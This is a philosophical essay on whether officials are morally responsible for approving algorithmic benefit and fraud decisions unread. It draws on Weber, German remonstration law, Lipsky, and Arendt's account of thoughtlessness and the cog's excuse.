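# The moral responsibility of officials who sign off on automated decisions without judging them

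## What officials sign and what responsibility requires

Public officials in many countries now decide cases with the help of software. A program processes a benefit claim, a visa application or a defendant's record and proposes an outcome, which an official then signs off. The sign-off, often just a click on "approve", gives the proposed decision legal effect. Some officials study the case first. Others sign because they trust the proposal, have no time, or cannot easily do anything else. What an official is morally responsible for when she signs without judging is an old question about office and obedience that software has made common. By 2025, researchers had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making in Britain alone, according to the Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state*.

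### From case file to legal effect

A case changes form several times before it reaches the official. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) traces these changes for a public employment service. The computer holds a few features of a job seeker's life, such as age and care duties. An algorithm uses them to predict, for instance, the person's chance of finding work within three months, and then uses the prediction to propose a treatment, such as a place on a training course. An official reviews the proposal and decides which treatment the person gets. The computer's data leave out much of the person's life. The official may know some of what is missing and can take it into account, though what the official adds may be insight or prejudice.

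Systems differ in how much of the decision they automate. A risk score only predicts how likely a person is to do something, so somebody still has to choose a cut-off for acting on it. A claimant with an estimated 30 per cent chance of fraud gets his money if the cut-off is 50 per cent but not if it is 20 per cent. A recommendation has that choice built in, since it proposes an outcome, but it has no legal effect until an official adopts it. A ranking only puts cases in order so that staff know which to open first. A case's place at the top doesn't show that it is fraudulent, because every case in the batch may be honest. Under full automation, the output takes effect without going through an official.

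Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish the strategic decision-maker, who picks the tool and its aims, from the practical decision-maker, who signs the decision. An official who adopts a recommendation therefore accepts both an estimate about the claimant and someone else's view of how much error is tolerable, and she may never have seen that view written down.

Real systems mix these types. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays advances to people waiting for their first benefit payment, and it uses a model to screen the requests for fraud. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the model processes claim data in real time and returns a probability of fraud. An employee reviews the available information for each high-risk request and approves or declines it, and the claimant can appeal. DWP states that a human makes every payment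 decision, but it also compares delays with those for requests "approved automatically", so some approvals evidently involve no employee. To prevent employees from deferring to the model in referred cases, DWP does not show them the score or tell them that the model sent the case, and it mixes control cases with the high-risk ones. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that employees rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years.

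### Why the law names an official

According to a 1979 IBM slide, a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. The philosopher Trystan Goetze quotes the slide in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, and expands on the argument. If a human adviser turns down a loan application, the applicant can ask for the reasons, dispute them and complain to the adviser's superior, but cannot do this with a program. When a decision is fully automated, there may also be no person who controlled the outcome or could have predicted it, a difficulty known as the responsibility gap.

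Administrative lawyers reach a similar conclusion from the rule against delegation. When a statute gives a decision to a particular person, that person generally may not hand it to someone else. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, Sales (2025) explains the rule partly in terms of responsibility, since improper delegation may let people "shuffle off responsibility and accountability which is properly theirs". Under the Carltona doctrine, an exception to this rule, authorised civil servants decide in their minister's name, but Sales warns against assuming that the exception covers software.

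An early provision in British benefits law, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, lets the Secretary of State's decisions be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Being responsible for running a computer is a lesser responsibility than being responsible for refusing a particular claim. Outside benefits law, the position is less clear. The *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), which sets the agenda of the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, lists as unanswered whether an automated system may lawfully carry out a given statutory function. New Zealand, which also lacks an overarching law on automated decisions, started its own review in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

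A compulsory signature closes the responsibility gap on paper. Whether it does so in fact depends on what the signer did before she signed.

### The caseworker and her ninety files

A benefits caseworker might start the day with ninety claims that a tool has flagged for fraud. The tool recommends refusing each one, and if she clicks "approve", the claimant loses the benefit. Unlike the DWP's employees, she knows where the recommendation comes from. She has 450 working minutes, an average of five per claim. If she takes fifteen minutes on each of twenty hard claims, she has about two minutes for each of the other seventy.

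Some of the flags are mistaken. In one case the tool has found a second claim from the same address and treated it as a duplicate, while a letter in the file explains that the second claim belongs to the claimant's brother. The letter is genuine. There are four ways in which the caseworker might come to approve this man's refusal:

1. She clicks "approve" without opening the file.
2. She has checked the tool's record, which shows that about 95 flags in 100 prove right, and she approves on the strength of that, again without opening the file.
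3. She reads the file, finds the letter unconvincing because it has no date or signature, and agrees with the tool.
4. She reads the file, believes the letter and thinks the department should pay. But an override, a decision to depart from what the system recommends, needs her supervisor's consent, and she approves the refusal instead.

The claimant gets the same refusal every time.

### Control and knowledge

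The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out two conditions that philosophers usually place on moral responsibility for an act. The control condition is that the person acted with enough freedom. The knowledge condition is that she was aware of the right things. The four candidates are what she was doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives open to her. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces the pair of conditions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart back at least to Aristotle.

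Take the caseworker who never opened the file. Nobody prevented her from opening this one, whatever the clock would have done to a careful reading of all ninety. Knowledge is what she seems to lack, since she had no idea that the letter existed. But she did know that she was refusing somebody, and that she had not looked. On one view, a person is sufficiently aware of an act's moral significance if she is aware of the features that make it wrong, even if the word "wrong" never crosses her mind, and not having looked is arguably such a feature. By the eightieth click, of course, she may not be thinking about anything. Philosophers divide over that too. Some require a conscious belief at the moment of action. Others accept a belief that lies dormant, because otherwise people could escape blame simply by not thinking about what they do. (Her ignorance may also be culpable, the result of an earlier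 failure for which she is to blame.)

Her control looks less secure on the theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes. They ask whether the process behind a person's behaviour responds to reasons. Someone under hypnosis fails the test because their behaviour "would be the same, no matter what reasons there were". Rubber-stamping, which is signing off whatever the case file says, comes uncomfortably close. But the caseworker would have stopped for a fire alarm, or for a notice that the tool had broken down. Her habit of clicking responds to reasons of that sort, just not to the claimant's own. So it seems right to say that she controls the habit, and that any responsibility she has for this man's refusal must come from her control over it.

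The caseworker who relied on the tool's record has control and a good deal of knowledge. If 95 flags in 100 are right, she should expect four or five wrongful refusals among the ninety, though she cannot tell which they are. She can hardly plead that she did not foresee them. Some philosophers think an agent must foresee the kind of event that occurred, but even they require only a belief that it could occur. She believes that a wrongful refusal could happen to any claimant on her list. It is still doubtful whether knowledge about a tool is the right kind of knowledge for refusing a person.

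An official who reads the file and agrees with the flag knows what she is doing and why. Her belief about the claimant is false, and if she formed it reasonably, it excuses her mistake, but the decision is still hers. It is uncertain whether she would have formed the same belief without the flag.

The caseworker who disagreed had the knowledge that responsibility requires, but it is less clear that she had the control. She could have asked her supervisor for consent or declined to sign. But suppose the supervisor always says no, so that the refusal goes out whatever she does. Harry Frankfurt gave a relevant example in 1969. Jones decides to do something, and Black will make him do it if he wavers, but Jones never wavers and Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons. The example has its critics, but it shows a difference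 between two of the caseworkers. The consent rule plays no part in what the caseworker who agreed does, just as Black plays no part in what Jones does, but it does explain why the dissenter signed. How far the rule excuses her depends on what she would have faced if she had asked for consent. If she would have lost her job, she acted under real pressure, but if she only wanted to avoid a tedious form, she acted for a poor reason of her own.

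### Automation bias

The worry about the caseworker who read and agreed is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), uses similar terms: "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Some works, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), also use the term for too little trust in machines, but the threat to a sign-off is too much trust.

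That entry also describes a case from 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried an advanced automated defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. Two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they assumed its system had given the crew information they themselves lacked.

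Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that people make when using automation. People commit errors of commission when they follow a machine's advice against the evidence or without checking it, as in the refusal of the man with the letter. They commit errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when a fraudulent claim goes through unflagged. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes both to automation bias. It also covers complacency, a related lapse that occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. A caseworker with a queue and five minutes for each file works in similar conditions, and she may not know whether she would have doubted the letter if no flag had come with it.

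### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" covers several different relations to an act. Hart illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson retells in *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because of his role, and responsible for the loss of the ship because he drank. He held the winter storms responsible, but the courts found him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths.

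Causal responsibility is the simplest of these, and even a storm can have it. All four caseworkers helped cause the refusal, as did whoever wrote the rule about shared addresses and whoever set the workload.

Only agents who can give reasons can be answerable, meaning that others can properly ask them to justify their acts. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, distinguishes two replies such a person can give. She can justify the act by showing that she had good enough reasons for it, or excuse it by showing that she had good enough reasons for the fear or confusion that led her to it. A man whom the wind has blown into a passer-by does neither, since he explains his movement as one would explain a falling branch. A caseworker who checked the tool's record and says "The system flagged it" is trying to justify her decision, whether or not she succeeds, while one who clicked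 without looking and says the same thing comes close to describing herself as part of the machinery.

An official may have to answer even for something she never considered. The legal scholar Peter Cane argues in *Role Responsibility* (2016) that responsibility in a public office rests on authority and power, whereas ordinary accounts of responsibility start from a person's physical and mental capacities. The Secretary of State, for example, answers for benefit refusals he has never heard of, because the statute gives him those decisions.

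Blameworthiness is harder to incur. On Johnson's account, a person is typically blameworthy if she could understand and control her behaviour, did something she was not supposed to do, and thereby caused harm. The caseworker who doubted the letter on reasonable grounds caused a wrongful refusal and must answer for it, but she can justify what she did, so blame would be out of place. Now suppose that the next unopened file in the queue belongs to a real fraudster. The caseworker treated him exactly as she treated the honest man, but this time she caused no harm, so on Johnson's account she escapes blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman holds that consequences add nothing to a person's degree of blameworthiness. On his view, she is equally blameworthy for both clicks. That seems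 the better view here, since she did not know which claimant was which.

Legal liability determines who must pay or put things right, and the law can impose it without fault. The claimant can appeal and recover his benefit without showing that the caseworker did anything blameworthy. Finally, the duties of a role exist before anything goes wrong, and they can conflict, since a caseworker may not be able to clear ninety files in a day and also decide each on its facts. An official can also be blameworthy without breaching them. The caseworker who disagreed may have broken no rule of her office, including the rule about consent, but she was the only one of the four who believed the refusal was wrong when she signed it.

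A required signature ensures that a department has somebody to question afterwards, but not that anyone judged the claim. What does an official owe the person whose case she signs, beyond following the procedure? And what would count as fulfilling that obligation, when the click looks the same in all four versions?

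## Weber on carrying out decisions as a duty of office

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the classic reasons for thinking that an official owes it to people to apply the rules faithfully and keep her own convictions out of it. His account of bureaucracy appears in *Economy and Society*, which his widow Marianne published in 1921–22. It describes an ideal type, a deliberately pure model that real organisations match only in part. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarise the model as a hierarchy of trained and disciplined public servants who follow rules and treat everyone impersonally.

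### Office, files and equal treatment

In Weber's model, an office is a fixed set of duties with limited powers attached. Rules settle which office may decide what, a principle he calls competence, and even a superior may not simply take over a subordinate's work. Anyone turned down by a lower office can appeal to the one above it. Officials qualify by training, draw a salary and usually keep their posts for life. Weber thinks laws that protect them from dismissal are meant to keep their decisions impersonal. In return for this security, officials accept a duty of loyalty to the purpose of the office rather than to a particular master.

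Officials work from written documents, "the files", and preserve them. They keep their office apart from their private life, so that public money never mixes with their own. They apply general rules that anyone with the right training can learn. An agency with the power to regulate a matter by decree may set a general rule for it, but may not issue a new command for each case.

All this makes administration impersonal. Weber's official works *sine ira et studio*, without anger or partiality, and a bureaucracy comes closer to perfection as it removes "love, hatred, and all purely personal, irrational, and emotional elements" from its business. Weber calls this process dehumanisation, in quotation marks. It has an advantage over the earlier system, in which a lord granted or withheld things out of sympathy, favour or gratitude, so people who came before him had to be liked. A benefit claimant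 who meets the conditions gets his money even if he is rude, friendless and of the wrong religion. Weber traces the regularity of modern administration to the demand for "equality before the law" and to a horror of privilege.

Weber also acknowledged that people without property gain little from formal equality. They want the state to even out their chances in life, which requires officials to look at particular people and their needs. He conceded in passing that bureaucracy sometimes makes it harder to handle a case in the way that best suits that case.

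### The judge as a vending machine

In *Economy and Society*, Weber describes a perfectly impersonal official, who would be hard to tell from a machine. He pictures the modern judge as an automaton. People put the legal documents and the fee in at the top, and the verdict comes out at the bottom, together with reasons read mechanically from the code. Later writers usually call this automaton a vending machine.

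Weber reports that lawyers of his day angrily rejected this image of the judge, and he suggests that they may have been angry because a consistently bureaucratic justice really would come close to it. He isn't quite recommending or mocking the image, though people often quote it as if he were doing one or the other. He adds that it is incomplete, because legislators themselves instruct judges to consider individual circumstances in some areas of law. Administrators have more freedom still, but they may not use it on a whim, because behind every act of a bureaucracy stands "a system of rationally debatable 'reasons'". Such a reason either brings the case under a rule or weighs ends against means.

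The legal theorist Duncan Kennedy calls Weber's attitude an "ambivalent endorsement" of legal formalism, the view that judges can deduce their decisions from a coherent body of rules. Critics in Weber's time objected that judges abused deduction to appear objective, but Weber did not join them. In *The Disenchantment of Logically Formal Legal Rationality*, Kennedy (2004) explains this by Weber's theory of authority, in which officials who reasoned formally from enacted law had to hold the system together once tradition and religious faith no longer made people accept the state's power.

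The fraud tool in the example of the caseworker and her ninety files is more like the vending machine than any judge was. It gives a debatable reason only for some outputs. "Second claim from the same address" is a reason in Weber's sense because it brings the case under a rule about duplicates, and the brother's letter rebuts it. A 70 per cent probability of fraud, given alone, does not bring the claimant under any rule. Whoever chose the cut-off weighed ends against means, but only once, for all claimants together, and the caseworker cannot debate that choice by reading this man's file.

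### Obedience after an objection

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber argues that a civil servant's honour lies in carrying out a superior's order conscientiously, "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Even if the order seems wrong to him, he must carry it out once he has formally objected and his superior has insisted. Without this self-denial, Weber says, "the whole apparatus would fall to pieces". A political leader's honour, by contrast, lies in taking exclusive personal responsibility for what he does, which he may not pass on to anyone.

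Weber does not set the argument out in steps, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. Elected politicians, and the superiors who answer to them, have the right to settle how the state treats people.
2. People in the same situation should get the same treatment, whichever official handles the file.
3. If officials acted on their own convictions, politicians would lose control of policy and treatment would vary from desk to desk.
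4. An official who thinks an order wrong can object to somebody who has the power to change it.
5. A superior who hears the objection and insists on the order becomes answerable for it.

It follows that an official who has objected in vain should carry out the order, and that she can do so honourably.

Weber's argument is better than its reputation suggests. If conscience entitles a kind official to pay the man with the letter against her orders, it also entitles her colleague to refuse a single mother whose way of life he dislikes. Neither official was elected, and the people they decide about cannot vote them out. Weber places responsibility with someone higher up, who has to defend the decision in public.

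The argument's weakest point, even when a human makes the decisions, is its assumption that the people at the top have a right to be there. Weber knew that a bureaucracy works for anyone who gains control of it. He observed that an occupying army needs to replace only the top officials, and the rest carry on. He called the individual official "only a small cog", a description that Hannah Arendt later refused to accept as an excuse.

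### From a superior's order to a system's output

The part of Weber's argument about equal treatment seems to hold up best when the caseworker has a recommendation in front of her instead of an order. A program gives the same output for the same data at any time of day, and it has no feelings about single mothers. An official who overrides it because a claimant's name makes her uneasy brings back the personal feelings that impersonality is meant to keep out.

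But impersonality excludes favour and dislike, not evidence such as a letter in the file. Weber lists "knowledge of the files" among the strengths of bureaucracy, alongside precision and speed. He also separates lawmaking, which sets general norms, from lawfinding, which applies them to concrete facts. An official who rewrites the rule on duplicate claims because she finds it harsh is making law, while one who reads the letter and concludes that the claim is not a duplicate is applying the law, which is her job. The caseworker who approves the refusal without opening the file therefore cannot appeal to Weber, since she has set aside no personal view and has not done the impersonal work of applying the rule to the facts.

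The premise about authority is weaker, because nobody has yet ordered the refusal when the recommendation reaches the caseworker. If she treats the recommendation as a command, she gives it an authority that nobody conferred. The analyst who chose the cut-off may work for a contractor and hold no office, let alone one above hers. A manager could order staff to follow the tool, and Weber's argument would apply to that order. But the manager would be answering for a policy of following the tool, without having formed a view on whether this man's claim duplicates his brother's.

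A caseworker who objects to the tool's result can correct the data and run it again, and a conversational system might even reply courteously to her doubts, but nobody has then taken over the decision from her. The developers could change the address rule for future claims, but they normally have no power over this one. Her supervisor does, because any override needs the supervisor's consent. The caseworker who believed the letter but still approved the refusal could therefore have raised her objection with her supervisor. Weber's defence of obedience depends on the official objecting first, so the refusal remains hers to answer for until she does. If she objects and the supervisor, having heard about the letter, insists on refusing, the supervisor answers for the refusal and the caseworker has at least Weber's kind of honour.

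Weber's account is also difficult to use as a defense of rubber-stamping. An official can carry out an order as if it agreed with his conviction only if he has a conviction about it. Weber's official forms a view, argues for it, and sets it aside when he loses. The caseworker who approves her eightieth file without opening it has no view of the case to argue for or set aside.

### The German duty of remonstration

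Weber mentions remonstrance only in passing and never says that officials must object, but in modern Germany they must. The Civil Servants Status Act, as published by the federal justice ministry, governs state and municipal officials and has a section headed "responsibility for lawfulness". A separate act for federal officials, reproduced on oeffentlicher-dienst.info, has a section with the same heading.

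Under Section 36 of the Status Act, an official bears "full personal responsibility" for the lawfulness of her official acts. If she doubts that an order is lawful, she must raise the doubt without delay through official channels. If her superior upholds the order and she still has doubts, she must turn to the next superior up. She must carry out the order only if that person confirms it, and she is then free of her own responsibility. She can insist on written confirmation.

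Even if her superiors confirm the order, she remains responsible if the conduct violates human dignity, or if it is a criminal or regulatory offence and she can recognise it as one. When delay would be dangerous and the higher superior cannot decide in time, she must carry out the order at once. The same relief from responsibility and the same exceptions apply, and she can ask for written confirmation immediately afterwards.

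The procedure addresses much of the worry about who is at the top, because some orders are not binding on anyone. It is also narrower than Weber's version, since it covers doubts about lawfulness, while Weber speaks of any order that "appears wrong". An official who thinks a lawful order is cruel can tell her superiors, but section 36 gives her no way to hand over responsibility for it.

Suppose the caseworker with the ninety files works for a German municipality. The tool's flag is not an order from a superior, so on a plain reading of section 36 she has nothing to remonstrate against and nobody who could relieve her of responsibility for the refusals she signs. Once her supervisor instructs her to let a refusal stand, she can take the matter one level higher and ask for the answer in writing. A senior official who has to put her own name to this man's refusal, with his brother's letter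 attached, has a good reason to read the letter.

However, officials remonstrate only when they have doubts, and automation bias may prevent doubts from forming. An expert statement to the Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, attributes this danger to anchoring, in which people who start from a proposed result adjust it too little and tend to recall information that fits it. An official who adopts an AI proposal in this way would have no doubts to report, and so would comply with the wording of section 36.

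The procedure also depends on contested orders being rare. An official can take one troubling instruction up two levels of the hierarchy, but she could hardly do so for five claims a day.

### How discretion left the front line

In Weber's scheme, people at the top make policy and people at the bottom apply it. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of officials who deal directly with the public, made so clean a division hard to believe. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, draw on Lipsky to argue that nobody can write instructions for every case these officials meet. The officials have to decide what vague laws mean, reconcile conflicting instructions and make countless small decisions on the spot. If that is right, an official often has to complete a decision herself before she can carry it out.

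The political theorist Bernardo Zacka (2017) goes further and finds value in the moral differences among officials. As Schmitz and Bryson present his argument, officials with different moral dispositions extend and correct one another's work, and some question instructions or blow the whistle. A bureaucracy gets its steadiness partly from this mixture. Lipsky's officials need discretion because written instructions don't cover every case, and Schmitz and Bryson note that a system that can process more information might one day reduce that need. But such a system also threatens the mixture Zacka values. They cite the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who likens AI systems to the indifferent official, one of the types Zacka describes, and fears what happens to the mixture if the same system is used everywhere.

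A Weberian can reply that a man whose claim goes to a strict caseworker gains nothing from the lenient one at the next desk, and that to him a variety of consciences looks like a lottery. That seems correct for individual outcomes, but the variety helps the department find mistakes. If one caseworker in twenty reads letters from brothers and complains about the address rule, the department can correct it for everybody, whereas if all twenty approve cases unread, the rule goes on catching brothers for years. Zacka's argument therefore gives officials a strong reason to speak up and a much weaker one to decide cases by their private morality, which is close to Weber's own position.

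In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis examined how computers had already changed officials' discretion, and described a movement through three kinds of bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets people and judges their cases herself. In a screen-level bureaucracy, she works through a computer, which structures what she enters and what she can decide. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles routine cases, and the remaining staff design it, maintain it or answer the public's questions. Schmitz and Bryson see the transfer of discretion from officials to IT systems as the core of this model. They add that, in practice, a fairly small number of system designers and data analysts end up with that discretion.

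The caseworker with the ninety files does not fit this scheme well. She signs each decision as a street-level official would, but most of the discretion has passed to whoever wrote the address rule and chose the cut-off. Those people are not her superiors in Weber's sense, so she cannot remonstrate with them. They, in turn, can say that they only built a system that makes recommendations and that an official decides.

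### Where responsibility disappears

Schmitz and Bryson call arrangements like this ethics sinks. An ethics sink is a responsibility gap that goes unnoticed because people wrongly treat something as a moral agent, a being that can bear responsibility. An everyday example is telling someone "The system refused you." Dividing the blame for a refusal is already hard when many people have contributed to it, and it gets harder if they can assign a share to the software.

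They argue that bureaucracies control officials through rewards and penalties, which work because officials have a lasting interest in their income, rank and liberty. A developer can build a program that responds to penalties, but its operator can instantly switch off the response or delete the memory of the penalty. Schmitz and Bryson therefore conclude that no digital system can be part of a chain of human responsibility. They compare AI to the muscles and sinews of an organisation, which add to its strength without choosing its direction. On this argument, a supervisor can relieve the caseworker of responsibility and a tool cannot, because only the supervisor then has something to lose.

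In their view, ethics sinks are avoidable because they result from choices about how to design the technology and the institution around it. They propose three rules. An agency should keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. It should make sure the people who use a system can verify that its outputs are correct. And it should introduce AI only where this harms neither the faithful execution of legislation nor stewardship, by which they mean the long-term stability that a civil service gives the public and the government.

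The word "just" in the first rule matters. The argument is that an accountable person needs both room for discretion and a reason to fear punishment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people who have only the fear "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a system they could not control. The caseworker is close to being one, since she has five minutes per claim and a supervisor who never consents to an override. A department that did no more than put her name on the refusals would have an unjust line of accountability.

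The framework looks too optimistic about verification. Schmitz and Bryson accept that nobody may be able to trace how a model reached its output, but argue that people can still check whether the output is right. In their example, a program highlights the disputed points in two documents, and a reader can check them against the documents. Fraud flags are harder to check because whether a claimant is honest may depend on facts that appear in neither the data nor the recommendation. An official can understand both perfectly and still be unable to tell. Their argument is also conceptual and includes no trial of the three rules in a working agency.

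They quote Weber's line about carrying out an order as if it matched one's conviction, but leave out the condition about remonstrance, and their rules give officials nowhere to take an objection. A department could fix this by naming, for each tool, a senior official with authority over individual cases who must answer a caseworker's objection by changing the outcome or confirming it in writing. Weber's argument would then apply to recommendations much as it does to orders, at least for claims the caseworker had time to read.

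## Arendt on thoughtlessness and the excuse of being a cog

Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organised the deportation of Jews to the extermination camps, went on trial in Jerusalem in 1961. His defence argued that he had been only a cog in the machinery, the same image Weber had used for the official. Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), a German-Jewish political theorist who had settled in the United States, reported on the trial for *The New Yorker* and made her articles into a book, *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963).

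In the book and her later essays, Arendt made four claims about officials who carry out what others have decided. She held that such people can do great harm through thoughtlessness, that bureaucracy is rule by nobody, that a replaceable person is still responsible for what she does, and that adults who obey are really giving support. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others.

### Thoughtlessness

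Arendt described what she saw in Eichmann as "the banality of evil". As the legal philosopher David Luban explains in *Arendt After Jerusalem*, she meant that the man was shallow, not that his crimes were ordinary, and she did not define the phrase until her 1971 lecture "Thinking and Moral Considerations". There she used it for evil deeds on a gigantic scale that she could not trace to "any particularity of wickedness, pathology, or ideological conviction" in the person who did them.

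Arendt thought Eichmann was unable to look at anything from somebody else's standpoint. In Vienna he had set up what he called an assembly line, which took in Jews with property and turned them out with only a passport and an order to leave. He still believed he had been helping them, because they wanted to emigrate. After his arrest he explained at length to a Jewish policeman why he had never risen above lieutenant colonel, and he expected sympathy. He spoke almost entirely in stock phrases and apologised to the court that officialese was his only language. Arendt thought these phrases protected him. In the 1971 lecture, as quoted by the website WIST (2021), she writes that clichés have the function of "protecting us against reality", by which she means the claim that facts make on our attention.

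Arendt did not think Eichmann was stupid or unaware of where the trains went. Thoughtlessness is therefore different from the ignorance that can excuse a person under the knowledge condition. An official can know every relevant fact about a decision without considering what it is like to receive it.

The caseworker who approves the refusal of the man with the letter without opening his file has not considered the matter from his side. She could also read every page as an auditor would and still never wonder what he will live on next week. "The system flagged it" can be a cliché in Arendt's sense, because it sounds like an account of the case and spares her from looking at it. The caseworker who believed the letter and approved the refusal anyway had seen his side, so thoughtlessness was not what was wrong with her decision.

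### Thinking and judging

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 essay that the Montréal Review republished in 2023, Arendt asks why a few Germans refused to take part in public life under the Nazis when nearly everyone around them went along. She answers that those few had asked themselves whether they could go on living with themselves after doing certain things. Arendt calls this thinking, a silent dialogue with oneself, and says it takes no great intelligence or education. She does not think they had firmer values, because respectable people with firm values had been the first to yield, exchanging one set of values for another.

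For Arendt, judging is a separate ability from thinking. It means recognising that a particular act is right or wrong when no rule gives the answer. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), an article that compares algorithmic decisions with Arendt's idea of politics, explains that a person judges by imagining how others would see the same thing from where they stand. Arendt, following Kant, calls this an "enlarged mentality". Thinking makes room for judgment because it unsettles fixed habits and lets a person see what not to do, though it does not produce positive instructions.

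The philosopher Joseph Beatty objected that if thinking has no positive results, nothing guarantees that it leads to respect for other people. That seems right, because a sufficiently complacent man could carry on an inner dialogue and remain satisfied with himself. The objection does less damage to Arendt's 1963 account of Eichmann. She used "thoughtlessness" for both a lack of inner dialogue and an inability to take another person's standpoint, and the failure she describes in Eichmann is the second, which is closer to what she later treated as a failure of judgment.

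An official needs to be able both to think and to judge. Thinking might make the caseworker stop at the eightieth click and ask whether she is content to be someone who refuses people without reading their claims. But it could not establish whether the letter is genuine, which is a question of evidence, or whether a rule about duplicate claims should apply to two brothers who share an address. She has to judge the brothers' case herself unless the regulations settle it, in which case she only has to apply them, as Weber's official would.

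### Rule by nobody

In *On Violence* (1970), Arendt defines bureaucracy as an intricate system of bureaus in which nobody can be held responsible, "neither one nor the best, neither the few nor the many". The quoted list refers to the classical forms of government, such as monarchy and aristocracy, to which she adds bureaucracy as the rule of nobody. She insists that this is still a kind of rule, and in a passage printed in The New York Review of Books she calls it "a tyranny without a tyrant", in which "there is nobody left with whom one could argue". She was trying to explain why student rebels of the 1960s attacked "the system" in general. According to a passage quoted in First Things' *Tyranny of Nobody*, they found it "impossible to localize responsibility and to identify the enemy".

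Weber had expected responsibility to pass up the hierarchy to a politician who could not pass it on. Arendt thought that officials routinely shift it around and that no one need end up responsible. A claimant who asks why the department stopped his benefit may get three answers that can all be true: the caseworker says the tool flagged him, the tool's developers say an official decides, and the minister's office says ministers do not comment on individual cases.

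Arendt's description applies to a "fully developed" bureaucracy, and few departments are one. A claimant who can appeal to a tribunal has somebody to argue with. Her remark suggests a fairly practical test of how close a department has come to rule by nobody, which is whether the claimant can reach anyone who can both hear his reasons and change the result. The caseworker can hear his reasons but cannot change the result without her supervisor's consent.

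### The cog's excuse and Arendt's answer

The excuse that Eichmann's defence offered can be set out as an argument:

1. A bureaucracy must be able to replace any of its members without changing the way it runs.
2. If this official had refused, somebody else would therefore have done the same, and the victims would have been no better off.
3. A person is responsible for a result only if his own choice made a difference to it.

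It would follow that the official is not responsible for the result.

Arendt accepts more of this than one might expect. She agrees that officials are replaceable, and she says that the defendants' claim that someone else would have done it is "indeed true" as a description of the system. Political scientists who want to know whether a system is good or bad rightly talk about cogs and wheels. But she thinks the description is useless as an excuse, for roughly these reasons:

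1. A court asks what a particular person did and why, and so does anyone who makes a moral judgment about him.
2. That somebody else would have done it is a fact about the post, and it remains true that this person did it.
3. He chose to take the post, or at least to stay in it.
4. If he wants to pass responsibility on, he has to name other people, who may then have to answer beside him. He cannot pass it to the system.

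Arendt holds that an official who calls himself a cog in the system is responsible for what he did, unless he was powerless to do anything else. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* she compares the cog's excuse to that of a criminal who cites the crime statistics and says that somebody had to commit that day's crimes.

Arendt's appeal to the courtroom proves less than she suggests. People set up courts to try individuals, so a defender of the cog could reply that courts are the wrong place to find out whether individuals are responsible. Her argument depends mostly on the point about staying in the post. When a defendant says that he was a cog, the court can ask why he became one or went on being one, which is a question about a choice he made. Frankfurt's story about Jones, who acts for his own reasons while Black stands ready to force him, also counts against the idea that a person must make a difference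 to the result to be responsible for it.

Arendt treats the system as a mitigating circumstance, as a court might treat a thief's poverty. She accepts complete powerlessness as a valid excuse but sets a high standard for it. Borrowing an example from the novelist Mary McCarthy, she says that a man who threatens to shoot you unless you kill your friend is only tempting you. The danger to your life may excuse you legally, but it does not justify the killing.

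If the caseworker with the ninety files resigned this morning and another took over her queue by lunchtime, she would, by Arendt's reasoning, be no less responsible for what she did yesterday. Software makes the excuse of being a replaceable cog a little weaker still. A short script could approve ninety refusals faster than she can, and where the law requires an official's decision, the department employs her for the one step the script may not perform. Another official could take that step in her place, but she can hardly call it trivial.

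### Guilt and political responsibility

Arendt limits guilt to people who have done something specific, but she holds that people can bear political responsibility for things they had no part in. Every government takes on the deeds and misdeeds of its predecessors, as Napoleon did when he said he would assume responsibility for everything France had done since Saint Louis. Arendt draws the same distinction in "Collective Responsibility", a reply to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which she agrees with him that one person can be liable for what another has done but cannot be guilty of it.

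A minister who inherits the fraud tool from the last government is politically responsible for its wrongful refusals from her first day in office. She must answer for them and correct them, though she is not guilty of any. She may become guilty if she learns about the address rule and leaves it in place. The caseworker has no political responsibility for the tool but may be guilty of particular refusals.

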